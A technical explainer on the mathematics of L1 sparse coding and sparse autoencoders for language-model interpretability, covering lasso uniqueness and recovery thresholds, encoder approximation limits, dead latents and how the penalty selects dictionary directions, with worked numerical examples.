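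*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) shows that if the dictionary's atoms are in general position, the lasso solution is unique and has at most d nonzeros for every input and every positive λ. General position excludes exact coincidences such as two identical atoms or, in three dimensions, four atoms on a plane that misses the origin. Such coincidences have probability zero if the dictionary's entries come from a continuous probability distribution. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) points out that general position is sufficient but not necessary.

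When an L1-penalized problem has more than one solution, the answer can depend on the solver. In one of Ryan Tibshirani's examples, with ten atoms in five dimensions, two algorithms found different optimal codes for the same problem, one using four atoms and the other three. All solutions to such a problem share the same reconstruction and L1 norm, and no two give an atom opposite signs. But someone reading off the active atoms could draw different conclusions from each code.

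The limit of d nonzeros is far too weak to explain the sparsity wanted from sparse autoencoders. With 512 neurons and 4,096 latents, it allows 512 active latents, whereas codes that people try to read have tens. When λ is close to zero, a typical input does activate 512 latents, because each facet of P has 512 corners and P, as it grows, first reaches almost every input inside a facet rather than on an edge or corner. The shape of the L1 ball therefore sets 3,584 of the 4,096 coefficients to zero, and any further zeros must come from the size of λ.

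### The residual as a projection

A second polytope shows how λ does this. The optimality conditions require every atom's inner product with the residual to lie between −λ and λ. The vectors that satisfy this for all atoms form a polytope, and *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* proves that the residual is the point of this polytope nearest to x. The reconstruction is x minus the residual.

With the three atoms and λ = 1, the outer atoms confine the residual to the square with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The middle atom cuts off two opposite corners, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which leaves a hexagon. An input inside the hexagon is its own residual, so its code is all zeros. An input outside has one active atom if the nearest point on the hexagon lies on a side between corners, and typically two if that point is a corner.

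For x = (3, 1), the nearest point is the corner (1, 0.41), where the first and middle atoms both reach the limit of 1. The reconstruction is (2, 0.59) and the code is (1.41, 0.83, 0). The outer atoms could both reach +1 only at (1, 1), which the middle atom's limit excludes. This also explains why the outer atoms never both have positive coefficients.

In d dimensions, when an input has k active atoms, the polytope's nearest point to it normally lies on a face with d − k dimensions. Raising λ enlarges the polytope without changing its shape. When the polytope is tiny compared with the input, the nearest point is usually a corner, where d atoms are active. As the polytope grows, the nearest point tends to move to higher-dimensional faces, where fewer atoms are active, until the polytope contains the input and no atoms are active.

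The penalty also limits how many atoms can be active. Each active atom has an inner product of ±λ with the residual. If the k active atoms are at right angles to each other, these inner products account for kλ² of the residual's squared length. The residual is never longer than x, so k can't exceed ‖x‖²/λ². For an input of length 1 and λ = 0.2, at most 25 atoms can be active, however many the dictionary contains. Overlap loosens the limit by a factor equal to the largest eigenvalue of the active atoms' matrix of inner products, which is 1 for atoms at right angles and grows when many of them point in similar directions.

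The projection also makes the reconstruction stable. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart, and the same holds for the remainders left after subtracting each projection from its point. If x moves, the reconstruction therefore moves by at most the same distance, even if the solution isn't unique and the solver switches from one set of atoms to another.

### How many active atoms can L1 recover?

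A small number of active atoms is useful only if they are the right ones. Suppose that an input really is a weighted sum of k atoms, with no noise. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, express the chance that basis pursuit finds these atoms and their coefficients as a ratio of face counts:

fraction recovered = (faces of P with k corners) / (faces of the cross-polytope with k corners).

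The fraction counts every choice of k atoms and their signs equally. In the three-atom example, it is 6/6 for codes with one active atom and 6/12 for codes with two.

Small drawings are a poor guide to how the ratio behaves in high dimensions. Suppose the entries of D are independent draws from a normal distribution, and d, m and k grow in fixed proportion. Each value of d/m then has a threshold for k/d. Below the threshold, the ratio tends to 1, so almost every face survives, and above it the ratio tends to 0. Donoho and Tanner put the threshold at 0.3848 when there are half as many dimensions as atoms.

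The threshold is higher if the coefficients can't be negative, as in most sparse autoencoders. The non-negative codes with an L1 norm of at most 1 form a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron, and at d/m = ½ its threshold is 0.5581. The restriction helps because it can rule out a wrong code with a smaller L1 norm than the correct one. If red, green and blue are at 120 degrees to each other, coefficients of 1 on red and green give the same point as a coefficient of −1 on blue. The blue code has an L1 norm of 1 rather than 2, so basis pursuit returns it unless negative coefficients are ruled out, in which case it correctly returns red and green.

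Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, give a formula that matches both thresholds to numerical precision. With g(t) = (1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution, it is

k/d = the maximum over t ≥ 0 of [1 − κ(m/d)g(t)] / [1 + t² − κg(t)].

Here κ is 2 for signed codes and 1 for non-negative codes. With 512 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, m/d is 8. The maximum is then 0.204 for signed codes, at t ≈ 1.65, and 0.264 for non-negative codes, at t ≈ 1.31. Multiplying by 512 gives about 104 active atoms for signed codes and 135 for non-negative codes. The table also includes a smaller dictionary and one the size of the largest that Bricken and colleagues trained on a layer of this width.

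| Atoms in 512 dimensions | Threshold for k, either sign | Threshold for k, non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 197 | 286 |
| 4,096 | 104 | 135 |
| 131,072 | 46 | 52 |

Increasing the dictionary from 4,096 atoms to 131,072, a factor of 32, cuts the thresholds by only a little more than half. Donoho and Tanner proved that both thresholds approach d/(2 ln(m/d)) when m is much larger than d. This formula gives 123 for 4,096 atoms, which is between the two exact values, and 46 for 131,072.

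These figures are for typical codes. Recovering every code with k active atoms is much harder. With 1,024 atoms, the thresholds are only 45 for signed codes and 68 for non-negative ones. They must be lower with 4,096, since adding atoms can only create more competitors.

L1 also recovers fewer codes than an exhaustive search would. If the atoms are in general position, 2k + 1 dimensions ensure that no two codes with k nonzeros give the same input. A search through all subsets of atoms could therefore recover up to 255 active atoms in 512 dimensions, though no computer could carry it out. Basis pursuit can recover fewer than half as many but needs only a standard convex solver.

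At finite sizes, the success rate falls over a range of k instead of all at once. If the widths that Donoho and Tanner measured carry over to 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, the rate falls from 90% to 10% as k rises by about 13.

*Living on the Edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) proves that sharp thresholds of this kind occur for convex penalties in general, again with random matrices. The argument starts from the changes to a code that don't raise its penalty, which form a cone. Recovery succeeds exactly when every nonzero change of this kind alters the reconstruction. In the three-atom example, the only changes that leave the reconstruction the same are multiples of (1, −1.41, 1). Subtracting a little of this vector from (1, 0, 1) lowers the L1 norm, so recovery fails. Recovery succeeds for (1, 0, −1) because adding or subtracting a little of the vector raises the norm.

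Amelunxen and colleagues assign each cone an effective dimension and show that the switch from failure to success happens when d reaches it. For a signed code with 104 nonzeros out of 4,096, their formula gives about 510, close to the threshold above.

### Do the thresholds apply to other dictionaries?

The theorem assumes normally distributed entries, which nobody expects a trained dictionary to have. Donoho and Tanner tested how much this matters by running 2,948,000 optimisations on eight other kinds of matrix, including matrices of random zeros and ones, random rows of Fourier-type and Hadamard matrices, and matrices whose entries are mostly zero. For each kind, they built inputs from k random columns and checked whether the solver returned the original code to six digits.

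The points where half the attempts succeeded lay almost exactly on the theoretical curves for both signed and non-negative codes. Statistical tests found differences from the Gaussian case, but these shrank as the matrices grew from 200 to 1,600 columns. The evidence favours a common threshold for large matrices but rules out exact agreement at finite sizes.

This is strong evidence about matrices whose columns are roughly independent, and Donoho and Tanner say their examples are somewhat like this. As exceptions, they give a matrix of all ones, which is useless for recovery, and some specially constructed matrices, which do notably better than random ones when codes are non-negative. A dictionary for a language model could easily have groups of related features with similar atoms, and for codes that mix atoms from the same group, 104 and 135 are probably too optimistic. The features active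 on a given token are also not a random selection, so the average over all combinations may not describe the ones that occur.

### Noise and the incoherence condition

Real activations aren't exact sums of a few atoms, and a sparse autoencoder's λ is not close to zero. Both make it harder to find the right atoms, and a nonzero λ does so even without noise.

Suppose the lasso has found the right atoms for a noiseless input. The penalty shrinks their coefficients, leaving a residual made of those same atoms. If an inactive atom overlaps with several of them, its inner product with the residual can exceed λ in magnitude. When it does, the code isn't optimal, and a wrong atom has to enter the code.

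The incoherence condition, also called the irrepresentable condition, rules this out. Each inactive atom has a closest approximation as a weighted sum of the truly active atoms. As Tibshirani and Wasserman state the condition, the absolute values of those weights must add up to at most 1 − γ for some positive margin γ.

In the three-atom example with the outer pair active, the middle atom's weights are both 0.71 and add up to 1.41. If both coefficients are positive, the residual would have to be (λ, λ), whose inner product with the middle atom is 1.41λ, above the limit of λ. Changing λ doesn't help because both sides of the comparison scale with it, and neither would more data or less noise. The condition uses absolute values to cover the worst combination of signs, so it can fail for a pair that the lasso can find. For example, if the outer atoms' coefficients have opposite signs, the two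 weights cancel and the middle atom's inner product with the residual is 0.

Noise uses up the margin γ. Suppose that only one atom is truly active, with a coefficient of 1, and a second atom lies at an angle θ to it. The second atom's weight is cos θ, which is below 1, so the condition holds. Now add noise of size ε at right angles to the first atom, on the side of the second. The second atom's inner product with the residual becomes λ cos θ + ε sin θ, and it stays out of the code only if

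ε ≤ λ tan(θ/2).

With λ = 0.1, the L1 solution contains only the right atom for noise up to 0.1 if the atoms are at right angles, up to 0.041 if they are 45 degrees apart, and up to 0.009 if they are 10 degrees apart. Raising λ increases these limits but shrinks the first atom's coefficient, which is 1 − λ and reaches zero at λ = 1. For noise of 0.1 and an angle of 10 degrees, λ would have to be at least 1.14, so no value of λ returns the right atom alone.

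Tibshirani and Wasserman therefore also require that the active atoms not be close to linearly dependent and that every true coefficient exceed a minimum proportional to λ. If all the conditions hold and λ is "chosen just right", the probability of finding exactly the right atoms tends to 1. They describe these assumptions as even less believable than those behind their other results on the lasso.

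A rough calculation for random atoms shows how strict the condition is, even if it only has to hold for the signs that actually occur. The inner product between the signed sum of k active atoms and any other atom varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). The largest of m such inner products is around √(2 ln m) standard deviations, so it stays below 1 only if k is less than about d/(2 ln m). For 512 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, that limit is 31 active atoms, while basis pursuit could recover 104 without noise. A code with tens of active latents is therefore well below the noiseless threshold but close to the limit for finding exactly the right atoms with a penalty.

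Basis pursuit can succeed where the lasso fails because it only requires that some vector have inner products of ±1 with the active atoms, matching their signs, and inner products of magnitude below 1 with the rest. For the lasso, the residual divided by λ must itself have this property. When it doesn't, the wrong atoms may enter with only small coefficients, and discarding small coefficients afterwards can then repair the code. Schneider and Tardivel cite a result that this works, when the true coefficients are large enough, under nearly the same condition as their test for sign patterns, which is that every other code with the same reconstruction as the pattern must have a strictly larger L1 norm. The outer pair with two positive coefficients fails this test too, so no cut-off can recover the original atoms in that case.

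## What changes when a trained encoder computes the code

A lasso solver runs a new optimization to find each input's code, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes each code in one pass, using the same weights for every input. Because gradient descent adjusts those weights rather than the codes themselves, the zeros come from a different source and several of the lasso's guarantees are weaker.

### From the input to the gradient

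In the SAE with 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, one training step works as follows.

1. The encoder subtracts a learned vector b from the input x, multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a bias c. W has one row per latent, so this gives 4,096 numbers, called pre-activations.
2. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces each negative pre-activation with zero. The result is the code, z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).
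3. The decoder adds up the atoms, weighted by the code, and puts b back: x̂ = Dz + b.
4. The loss for this input is ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.
5. Backpropagation finds the slope of the loss with respect to W, D, b and c, and the optimiser moves each of them slightly to lower the average loss over a batch.

Bricken and colleagues took a million such steps, with 8,192 activation vectors per batch. Their network has about 4.2 million adjustable numbers, none of which is a coefficient of a code. The penalty applies to z, which the encoder computes afresh for each input. The weights have no L1 penalty pushing them individually to zero, so each atom can involve every neuron, and most involve many. Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found that 92% of the atoms could not be explained well by ten or fewer neurons, as he reports in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues'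 paper.

Because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, the L1 norm of a code is the sum of its entries, and the L1 ball reduces to a simplex. For two latents this is the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), a quarter of the diamond. The optimality conditions for this non-negative lasso are also slightly looser. An active atom must still have an inner product of exactly λ with the residual r, but an inactive atom only needs dᵢ·r ≤ λ. The coefficient of an atom that points away from the residual therefore stays at zero, however negative the inner product.

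*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls non-negativity a very mild assumption, because a dictionary can include the negative of every atom. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, object that in practice non-negativity requires two latents for a contrast, such as male and female, that one signed coefficient could represent.

### Why the atoms need a fixed length

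Doubling the length of every atom and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty. An SAE can make this change easily, because dividing a latent's encoder row and bias by 2 divides its output by 2 on every input. With no limit on the atoms' length, training could bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without switching off any latents.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for fixing the length of each atom. Bricken and colleagues also kept every atom at length 1. Resetting the lengths after each training step worked, but they got a slightly lower loss by also removing the part of the gradient that would have changed an atom's length.

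The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a different solution, which lets the lengths vary and multiplies each coefficient's penalty by the length of its atom:

λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

Doubling an atom and halving its coefficient now leaves the penalty unchanged too. After training, one can rescale each atom to length 1 and multiply its encoder row and bias by the old length without changing the reconstructions. The two versions therefore have the same loss for the same function and differ only in how training proceeds. Anthropic nevertheless considered this the most important change from the earlier recipe.

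### Where the zeros come from

A ReLU latent with encoder row wᵢ and bias cᵢ outputs exactly zero whenever wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ ≤ 0. The inputs that meet this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary. If the inputs are spread evenly around b, a latent with random weights and no bias outputs zero for about half of them. With 4,096 such latents, about 2,048 would be active on a typical input, so a ReLU alone gives exact zeros but not a sparse code.

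The penalty supplies the rest by moving the boundaries. For one input, the slope of the loss with respect to an active coefficient zᵢ is λ − dᵢ·r. A gradient step with step size η therefore changes the latent's bias and encoder row by

η(dᵢ·r − λ) and η(dᵢ·r − λ)(x − b).

If the atom's inner product with the residual is below λ, the latent reduces the error too little to offset its penalty. The gradient step then lowers the bias and turns the encoder row away from this input, so the latent responds more weakly to similar inputs. Over many steps, this moves the latent's boundary until the latent is zero for most inputs. Bricken and colleagues report that their trained latents typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million.

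In Anthropic's SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on the neurons of a one-layer model, the number of active latents depended strongly on λ, even though the ReLU stayed the same. About 100 latents were active per input at λ = 2, 39 at λ = 5 and 20 at λ = 10. The normalised reconstruction error rose from 0.03 to 0.07 and then 0.13. These λ values are for a loss with no ½ in front of the squared error.

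The quantity dᵢ·r − λ also appears in the lasso's optimality conditions, which require it to be zero for every active atom on every input. An SAE's weights stop moving when their gradient steps average to zero, so this quantity only has to be zero on average over the inputs on which the latent fires. The lasso would also switch on an inactive atom whose inner product with the residual exceeded λ. The SAE's gradient for that input doesn't do this, because a latent that outputs zero contributes no gradient to its own encoder weights.

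The encoder's ReLU also explains why ordinary gradient descent produces exact zeros in an SAE, although it usually doesn't when it adjusts a coefficient directly. The optimiser only has to move a pre-activation to any value below zero, and the ReLU then outputs exactly zero.

### When one pass gives the exact answer

When the atoms have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, soft thresholding the inner products Dᵀx gives the lasso code. Without negative coefficients, the rule turns each inner product u into max(u − λ, 0), so the whole code is

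z = ReLU(Dᵀx − λ),

which is an SAE encoder whose rows are the atoms and whose biases are all −λ. For x = (1.2, −0.8) and λ = 0.5, with atoms along the axes, it gives (0.7, 0). The ordinary lasso would give (0.7, −0.3).

The one-pass formula fails when atoms overlap. Take d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), x = (1, 0) and λ = 0.1. The input is exactly d₁, and the lasso code is (0.9, 0). This leaves the residual (0.1, 0), whose inner product with d₂ is 0.08. That is below λ, so the coefficient of d₂ stays at zero. The one-pass formula instead compares each atom with the whole input. The inner products are 1 and 0.8, and subtracting λ from each gives the code (0.9, 0.7), which reconstructs the input as (1.46, 0.42). Its loss is 0.354, compared with 0.095 for the lasso code.

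### What learned encoder weights can repair

The encoder rows need not equal the atoms. In this example, the gradient from the single input x = (1, 0) already starts to separate them. With a step size of 0.1, it changes the second latent's row from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.728, 0.6) and its bias from −0.1 to −0.172. This tilts the row away from d₁, the atom causing the false alarm.

Making each encoder row perpendicular to the other latent's atom fully corrects the codes. With rows w₁ = (1, −1.33) and w₂ = (0, 1.67) and both biases at −0.1, the encoder gives (0.9, 0) for input d₁ and (0, 0.9) for d₂, the same codes as the lasso. The cosine of the angle between each row and its own atom is now 0.6.

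Trained SAEs show the same kind of tilt. Bricken and colleagues describe three latents for different types of base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits). The latents' atoms are similar, but their encoder rows point further apart, which helps distinguish the types. In Nanda's replication, the median cosine between a latent's encoder row and its atom was only 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues instead tied the weights, using the atoms themselves as encoder rows. This halves the memory needed and makes it clear which direction represents each feature, but only the biases can then stop a latent from firing when its feature is absent. Lowering the second latent's bias to −0.8 would stop it from firing on the input (1, 0), but it would still fire on (2, 0), and its response to d₂ would drop to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues found that tying the weights caused no loss of performance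 on the residual stream (the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to), but some loss on the outputs of neurons.

Tilting also amplifies noise in other directions, because a row orthogonal to d₂ has to be longer. For x = (1, −0.3), which is d₁ plus some noise, the lasso code is still (0.9, 0), but the repaired encoder gives (1.3, 0).

Even with these two atoms, no choice of W and c matches the lasso on every input, because a ReLU latent switches on at a straight boundary and the lasso's boundary for d₂ bends where d₁ becomes active. If x₁ is below 0.1, d₁ is inactive and d₂ comes on when 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ exceeds 0.1. If x₁ is larger, d₁ accounts for most of the first coordinate, and d₂ comes on when x₂ exceeds 0.033, whatever the value of x₁. The original encoder row's boundary follows the first part of the lasso's boundary, and the tilted row's boundary is parallel to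 the second.

### The encoder as one step of a solver

Zhu and colleagues derive the SAE encoder from the first proximal step of a lasso solver. From z = 0 with a step size of 1, the gradient step gives Dᵀ(x − b). Applying the threshold for an L1 penalty on non-negative codes then gives ReLU(Dᵀ(x − b) − λ), the one-pass formula. This becomes an SAE encoder when a learned matrix replaces Dᵀ and a learned bias replaces the constant terms.

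On the two-atom example, the first step gives (0.9, 0.7). Later steps compare the atoms with the residual instead of the whole input, so the solver can correct the second atom's false activation. The second step gives (0.34, 0), which overcorrects the first coefficient, and the third gives (0.9, 0.43). The errors shrink until the thirteenth step reaches (0.9, 0) exactly. An SAE stops after the first step and relies on its learned weights to make up for the other twelve.

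Zhu and colleagues also show that changing the penalty changes the activation function:

- An L1 penalty on non-negative codes gives max(u − λ, 0), a ReLU with a shift.
- An L0 penalty on non-negative codes gives JumpReLU, which is hard thresholding at √(2λ) with negative values set to zero.
- A cap of k nonzeros gives TopK, which keeps the k largest positive values.

They then treat the plain ReLU, max(u, 0), as the L1 case with λ approaching zero, and JumpReLU and TopK as corresponding to L0 penalties that do not vanish. They think this explains why JumpReLU and TopK perform better. The encoder's learned bias weakens this explanation because it can absorb a shift of −λ. The same encoder can be written as a plain ReLU with one bias or a shifted ReLU with another, so the activation function alone doesn't determine λ. The λ in the training loss is well above zero in either case. The lemma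 does identify a real difference in form, since JumpReLU doesn't subtract anything from the values it keeps.

An encoder becomes more capable when it runs more steps of iterative soft thresholding. In Learned ISTA (LISTA), each layer of a network performs one such step with learned weights. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* points out that a two-layer LISTA with a learnable starting code has the same form as a ReLU SAE. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the usual encoder with one that repeats a learned step five times, feeding the previous code back in each time. Its results changed little between three and ten steps.

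### The amortisation gap

In statistics, amortised inference means learning one function that predicts the answer for every input, so that computation is shared across the dataset instead of spent on a separate search for each input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the predicted code and the best one. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough to represent the best codes and training finds the right weights.

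O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a standard SAE encoder fails the first requirement when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together. The three colours at 120 degrees to each other show why. Suppose the latent for red must equal the amount of red in any mixture of at most two colours.

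For red alone, the output must equal the amount of red at every strength, so the bias must be zero and the inner product of the encoder row w with red must be 1. For one unit each of red and green, the output must still be 1, so w·green must be 0. By the same argument, w·blue must be 0. But the three colour vectors add up to zero, so red is minus the sum of green and blue, and w·red must also be 0, which contradicts the requirement that it be 1.

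The general proof is similar. The encoder can recover every pair of features correctly only if no feature affects another's pre-activation. The matrix of each latent's response to each feature is then diagonal and has rank m. But the responses are all computed from a d-dimensional activation vector, so the rank can be at most d, which is a contradiction when m > d.

In the colour example, basis pursuit with non-negative codes recovers every mixture of two colours correctly. Given one unit each of red and green, an encoder whose rows are the colour vectors picks the right latents but gives each a strength of ½. The theorem shows only that some error must occur, not that it must be large or that the wrong latents must fire. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier work proved one-layer ReLU encoders can recover most random sparse codes if their weights start close enough to the true dictionary.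 The theorem also counts any inexact strength as an error, a standard the lasso itself fails at any positive λ because it shrinks the strengths.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true coefficients and the best-matching latents. When they supplied the true codes as training targets, an encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary, searching for each input's code separately scored highest. But when the dictionary came from an SAE, the same search scored about the same as the SAE itself.

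In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested encoders on combinations of features that had not occurred together in training. The SAEs did badly, and replacing the encoder with FISTA, a faster version of iterative soft thresholding, did not close the gap when they kept the SAE's dictionary. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly. They conclude that the main problem is the learned dictionary, whose atoms often point in the wrong directions.

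The encoder does limit the codes in SAEs trained on language models, but a better search over the same atoms has given mixed results and often gains little. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) summarises tests in which Sun and colleagues refined the codes of existing SAEs with extra ISTA steps. Reconstruction improved, but for one type of SAE, scores on probing tasks, which check whether latents match known concepts, hardly changed. In standard SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia, searching for each code from scratch improved some measures of how selectively latents matched their concepts, but it also increased the number of dead latents.

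### Is a weak encoder an advantage?

Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder partly to avoid recovering features the language model itself cannot use. They reasoned that exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so the model is certainly not doing it. An SAE has almost the same architecture as a transformer's layers of neurons, so it should be about as good at separating overlapping features.

O'Neill and colleagues find this too restrictive, because a model's activations come from several rounds of attention and neuron layers. They trained three encoders on activations from GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. These were a standard SAE, an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and an iterative solver. GPT-4o then wrote descriptions of 500 latents from each, and a second instance used the descriptions to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The median score, on a scale from 0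 to 1, was 0.83 for the encoder with the extra layer and about 0.6 for the other two.

This is good evidence that a stronger encoder doesn't have to produce unreadable latents. It doesn't address the original concern, since a latent can be easy to describe and still play no part in the model's computation. O'Neill and colleagues also couldn't explain the size of the advantage, and they suspected that they had trained the iterative solver poorly. The solver produced no exact zeros, so they had to count values below 0.00001 as zero.

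The NP-hardness argument is also weaker than it sounds, because the L1 problem is convex and a few proximal steps take only a few layers to compute. Later layers in a deep model could in principle compute them. Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer model, which has no later neurons to do this, so their caution makes more sense for that model.

### Dead latents

A latent is dead if it outputs zero on every input, or in practice on every input in a long stretch of training. Its encoder row and bias then receive no gradient from the loss, and neither does its atom, whose gradient is proportional to the latent's output. The latent can revive only if changes elsewhere, for instance in b, bring some input back across its boundary. The lasso doesn't have this problem, because its solver optimizes over all the atoms again for each input.

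Bricken and colleagues list several settings that increase the number of dead latents, including a high learning rate, small batches and repeated data. To deal with the problem, they used resampling. Four times during training, they found the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and gave each one a new atom pointing towards an input that the SAE reconstructed badly. They gave its encoder row the same direction but only a fifth of the average length, so that the latent would fire weakly at first and not disturb the others. Even so, according to the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), most latents died in the very wide autoencoders.

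Two months later, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, with no resampling. Anthropic still used an L1 penalty but weighted it by atom length, initialized each encoder row in the direction of its atom, and raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. It did not test every change separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

### Does the L1 geometry kill latents?

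Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that dead latents result from the shape of the L1 problem. They treat the encoder as approximating the function that maps each input to its lasso code. When active atoms are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the code.

For two active atoms at an angle θ, the code can move up to 1/√(1 − cos θ) times as far as the input. This factor is 1 at right angles, 2.2 for the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 8.1 for atoms 10 degrees apart. The lasso's reconstruction, by contrast, never moves further than the input. An encoder can respond this steeply only if its weights are large. Encoder rows perpendicular to the other latent's atom, as in the repair above, need length 1/sin θ, which is 1.67 for the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and 5.8 at 10 degrees.

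According to Chaudhry and colleagues, gradient descent keeps the weights too small for the encoder to follow the lasso code. Training then pushes the pre-activations of the unstable latents below zero, where the ReLU gives them no gradient, so they stay dead. Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net, adds an L2 term that limits the sensitivity and adjusts the L1 penalty for each latent.

The first half of this argument is sound, except that Chaudhry and colleagues call the lasso's solution map discontinuous. For atoms in general position, the solution is unique and changes continuously, though steeply, with the input. It can jump only in special cases, such as duplicate atoms. The step from a steep target to a dead latent is plausible but not proven. Their theorems cover the exact solutions of the modified problem, not what gradient descent does to an encoder.

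The loss also rises little when the encoder fails to follow the steepest parts of the map. If two atoms are 10 degrees apart, using one in place of the other leaves a squared error of only about 3% of the input's squared length. One of the two latents could die because it is nearly redundant.

The experiments support a link between dead latents and overlapping atoms, but not specifically between dead latents and L1. In synthetic data with 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, the L1-type methods produced few dead latents when the atoms were independent. When typical pairs of atoms had a cosine of about 0.9, 97.7% of latents were dead in a TopK SAE with 16 active latents, compared with 40.9% in the adaptive elastic net. TopK has no L1 penalty, so an unstable L1 solution cannot have caused its dead latents. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive elastic net still left between 39% and 55%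 of latents dead, which Chaudhry and colleagues attribute partly to too little training data for rare features. Anthropic's figure of under 1% is the clearest evidence that an L1 penalty need not produce many dead latents.

### The lasso's properties in a trained SAE

The right-hand column assumes an L1 SAE with atoms of length 1, trained until its average gradient is zero.

| Exact lasso | L1 sparse autoencoder |
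|---|---|
| Some coefficients are exactly zero | Also true, because each ReLU outputs zero on a half-space |
| Raising λ tends to leave fewer atoms active | Also true, on average over the data |
| Each active atom has an inner product of λ with the residual | True only on average over the inputs on which the latent fires |
| No inactive atom has an inner product above λ | No guarantee, and a dead latent can break the rule repeatedly |
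| At most d atoms are active, if they are in general position | No guarantee |
| The reconstruction moves no further than the input | No guarantee |

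## How the penalty chooses the dictionary's directions, rightly and wrongly

A suitable λ or encoder bias is enough to produce a code with many zeros, even if no dictionary atom matches a feature of the language model. Sparsity is linked to meaning because training also moves the atoms, and the L1 penalty is lower for some directions than for others. The penalty is lowest for the features' own directions when the features are rare and independent, but it is often lowest for mixtures of features that tend to occur together.

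### Two features and a turned pair of axes

Suppose the activations contain two perpendicular features of strength 1, each active independently with probability p. The dictionary has two perpendicular atoms, coefficients can be negative, and the code reconstructs every input exactly. Only the angle of the atoms relative to the features is left to choose.

If the atoms lie on the features, an input with one active feature has an L1 norm of 1 and an input with both has an L1 norm of 2, so the average is 2p. Now turn the atoms by 45 degrees. The input (1, 0) needs coefficients of 0.71 and −0.71 in size and sign, which cost 1.41. The input (1, 1) lies along a single atom and also costs 1.41. At least one feature is active with probability 2p − p², so the true axes are cheaper when

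2p < √2(2p − p²), which means p < 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59.

At p = 0.1, the average penalty is 0.20 for the true axes and 0.27 for the diagonals. At p = 0.8, the diagonals have the lower average penalty, 1.36 compared with 1.60 for the true axes.

The average penalty is a concave function of the angle between 0 and 45 degrees, so it is lowest at one of those two angles. Turning the dictionary a small angle of θ radians away from the true axes adds about θ to the penalty on inputs with one feature, but subtracts only about θ² from the penalty on inputs with both. The true axes are therefore a local minimum for every p below 1, and training that starts close enough to them would stay there even at p = 0.8.

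An L2 penalty doesn't favor any orientation of the atoms, because rotating them doesn't change the L2 norm of the code. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, can't identify the true axes either, because the variance here is the same in every direction. Counting nonzeros does pick out the true axes, with a slightly higher threshold of p = 2/3.

Olshausen and Field relied on this preference for low-penalty directions to learn dictionary atoms from image patches, long before sparse autoencoders. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026), neuroscientists have since used dictionary learning to model how brains process sensory input.

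Most SAEs rule out negative coefficients, which makes the two-atom case even clearer, because no turned pair of perpendicular atoms can then reconstruct both (1, 0) and (0, 1). But an SAE usually has spare atoms, and at any p a third atom along the diagonal would lower the penalty for (1, 1), as the middle atom did in the three-atom example.

### Recovery theorems and their conditions

The two-feature calculation assumes that the atoms are perpendicular and that the features occur independently. General theorems need similar assumptions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that many dictionaries can reproduce the same data, and that the true one can be identified only under strong structural assumptions, even without noise. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites a proof by Wang, Wu and Yu that, for dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions,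 the true dictionary is the unique sharp local minimum of the L1 objective. The minimum is "sharp" in the same sense as in the example above, where the objective rises in proportion to the angle of the turn.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a recovery theorem for an SAE with more features than dimensions. It assumes that:

- every input is an exact sum of a small, bounded number of features with non-negative strengths
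- the feature directions are independent random vectors
- all features are about equally common and reasonably strong when active
- no feature shares more than a small fraction of its occurrences with any other feature, where "small" means well below 1/√n for n features
- the SAE is wide enough, and its biases lie in a certain range.

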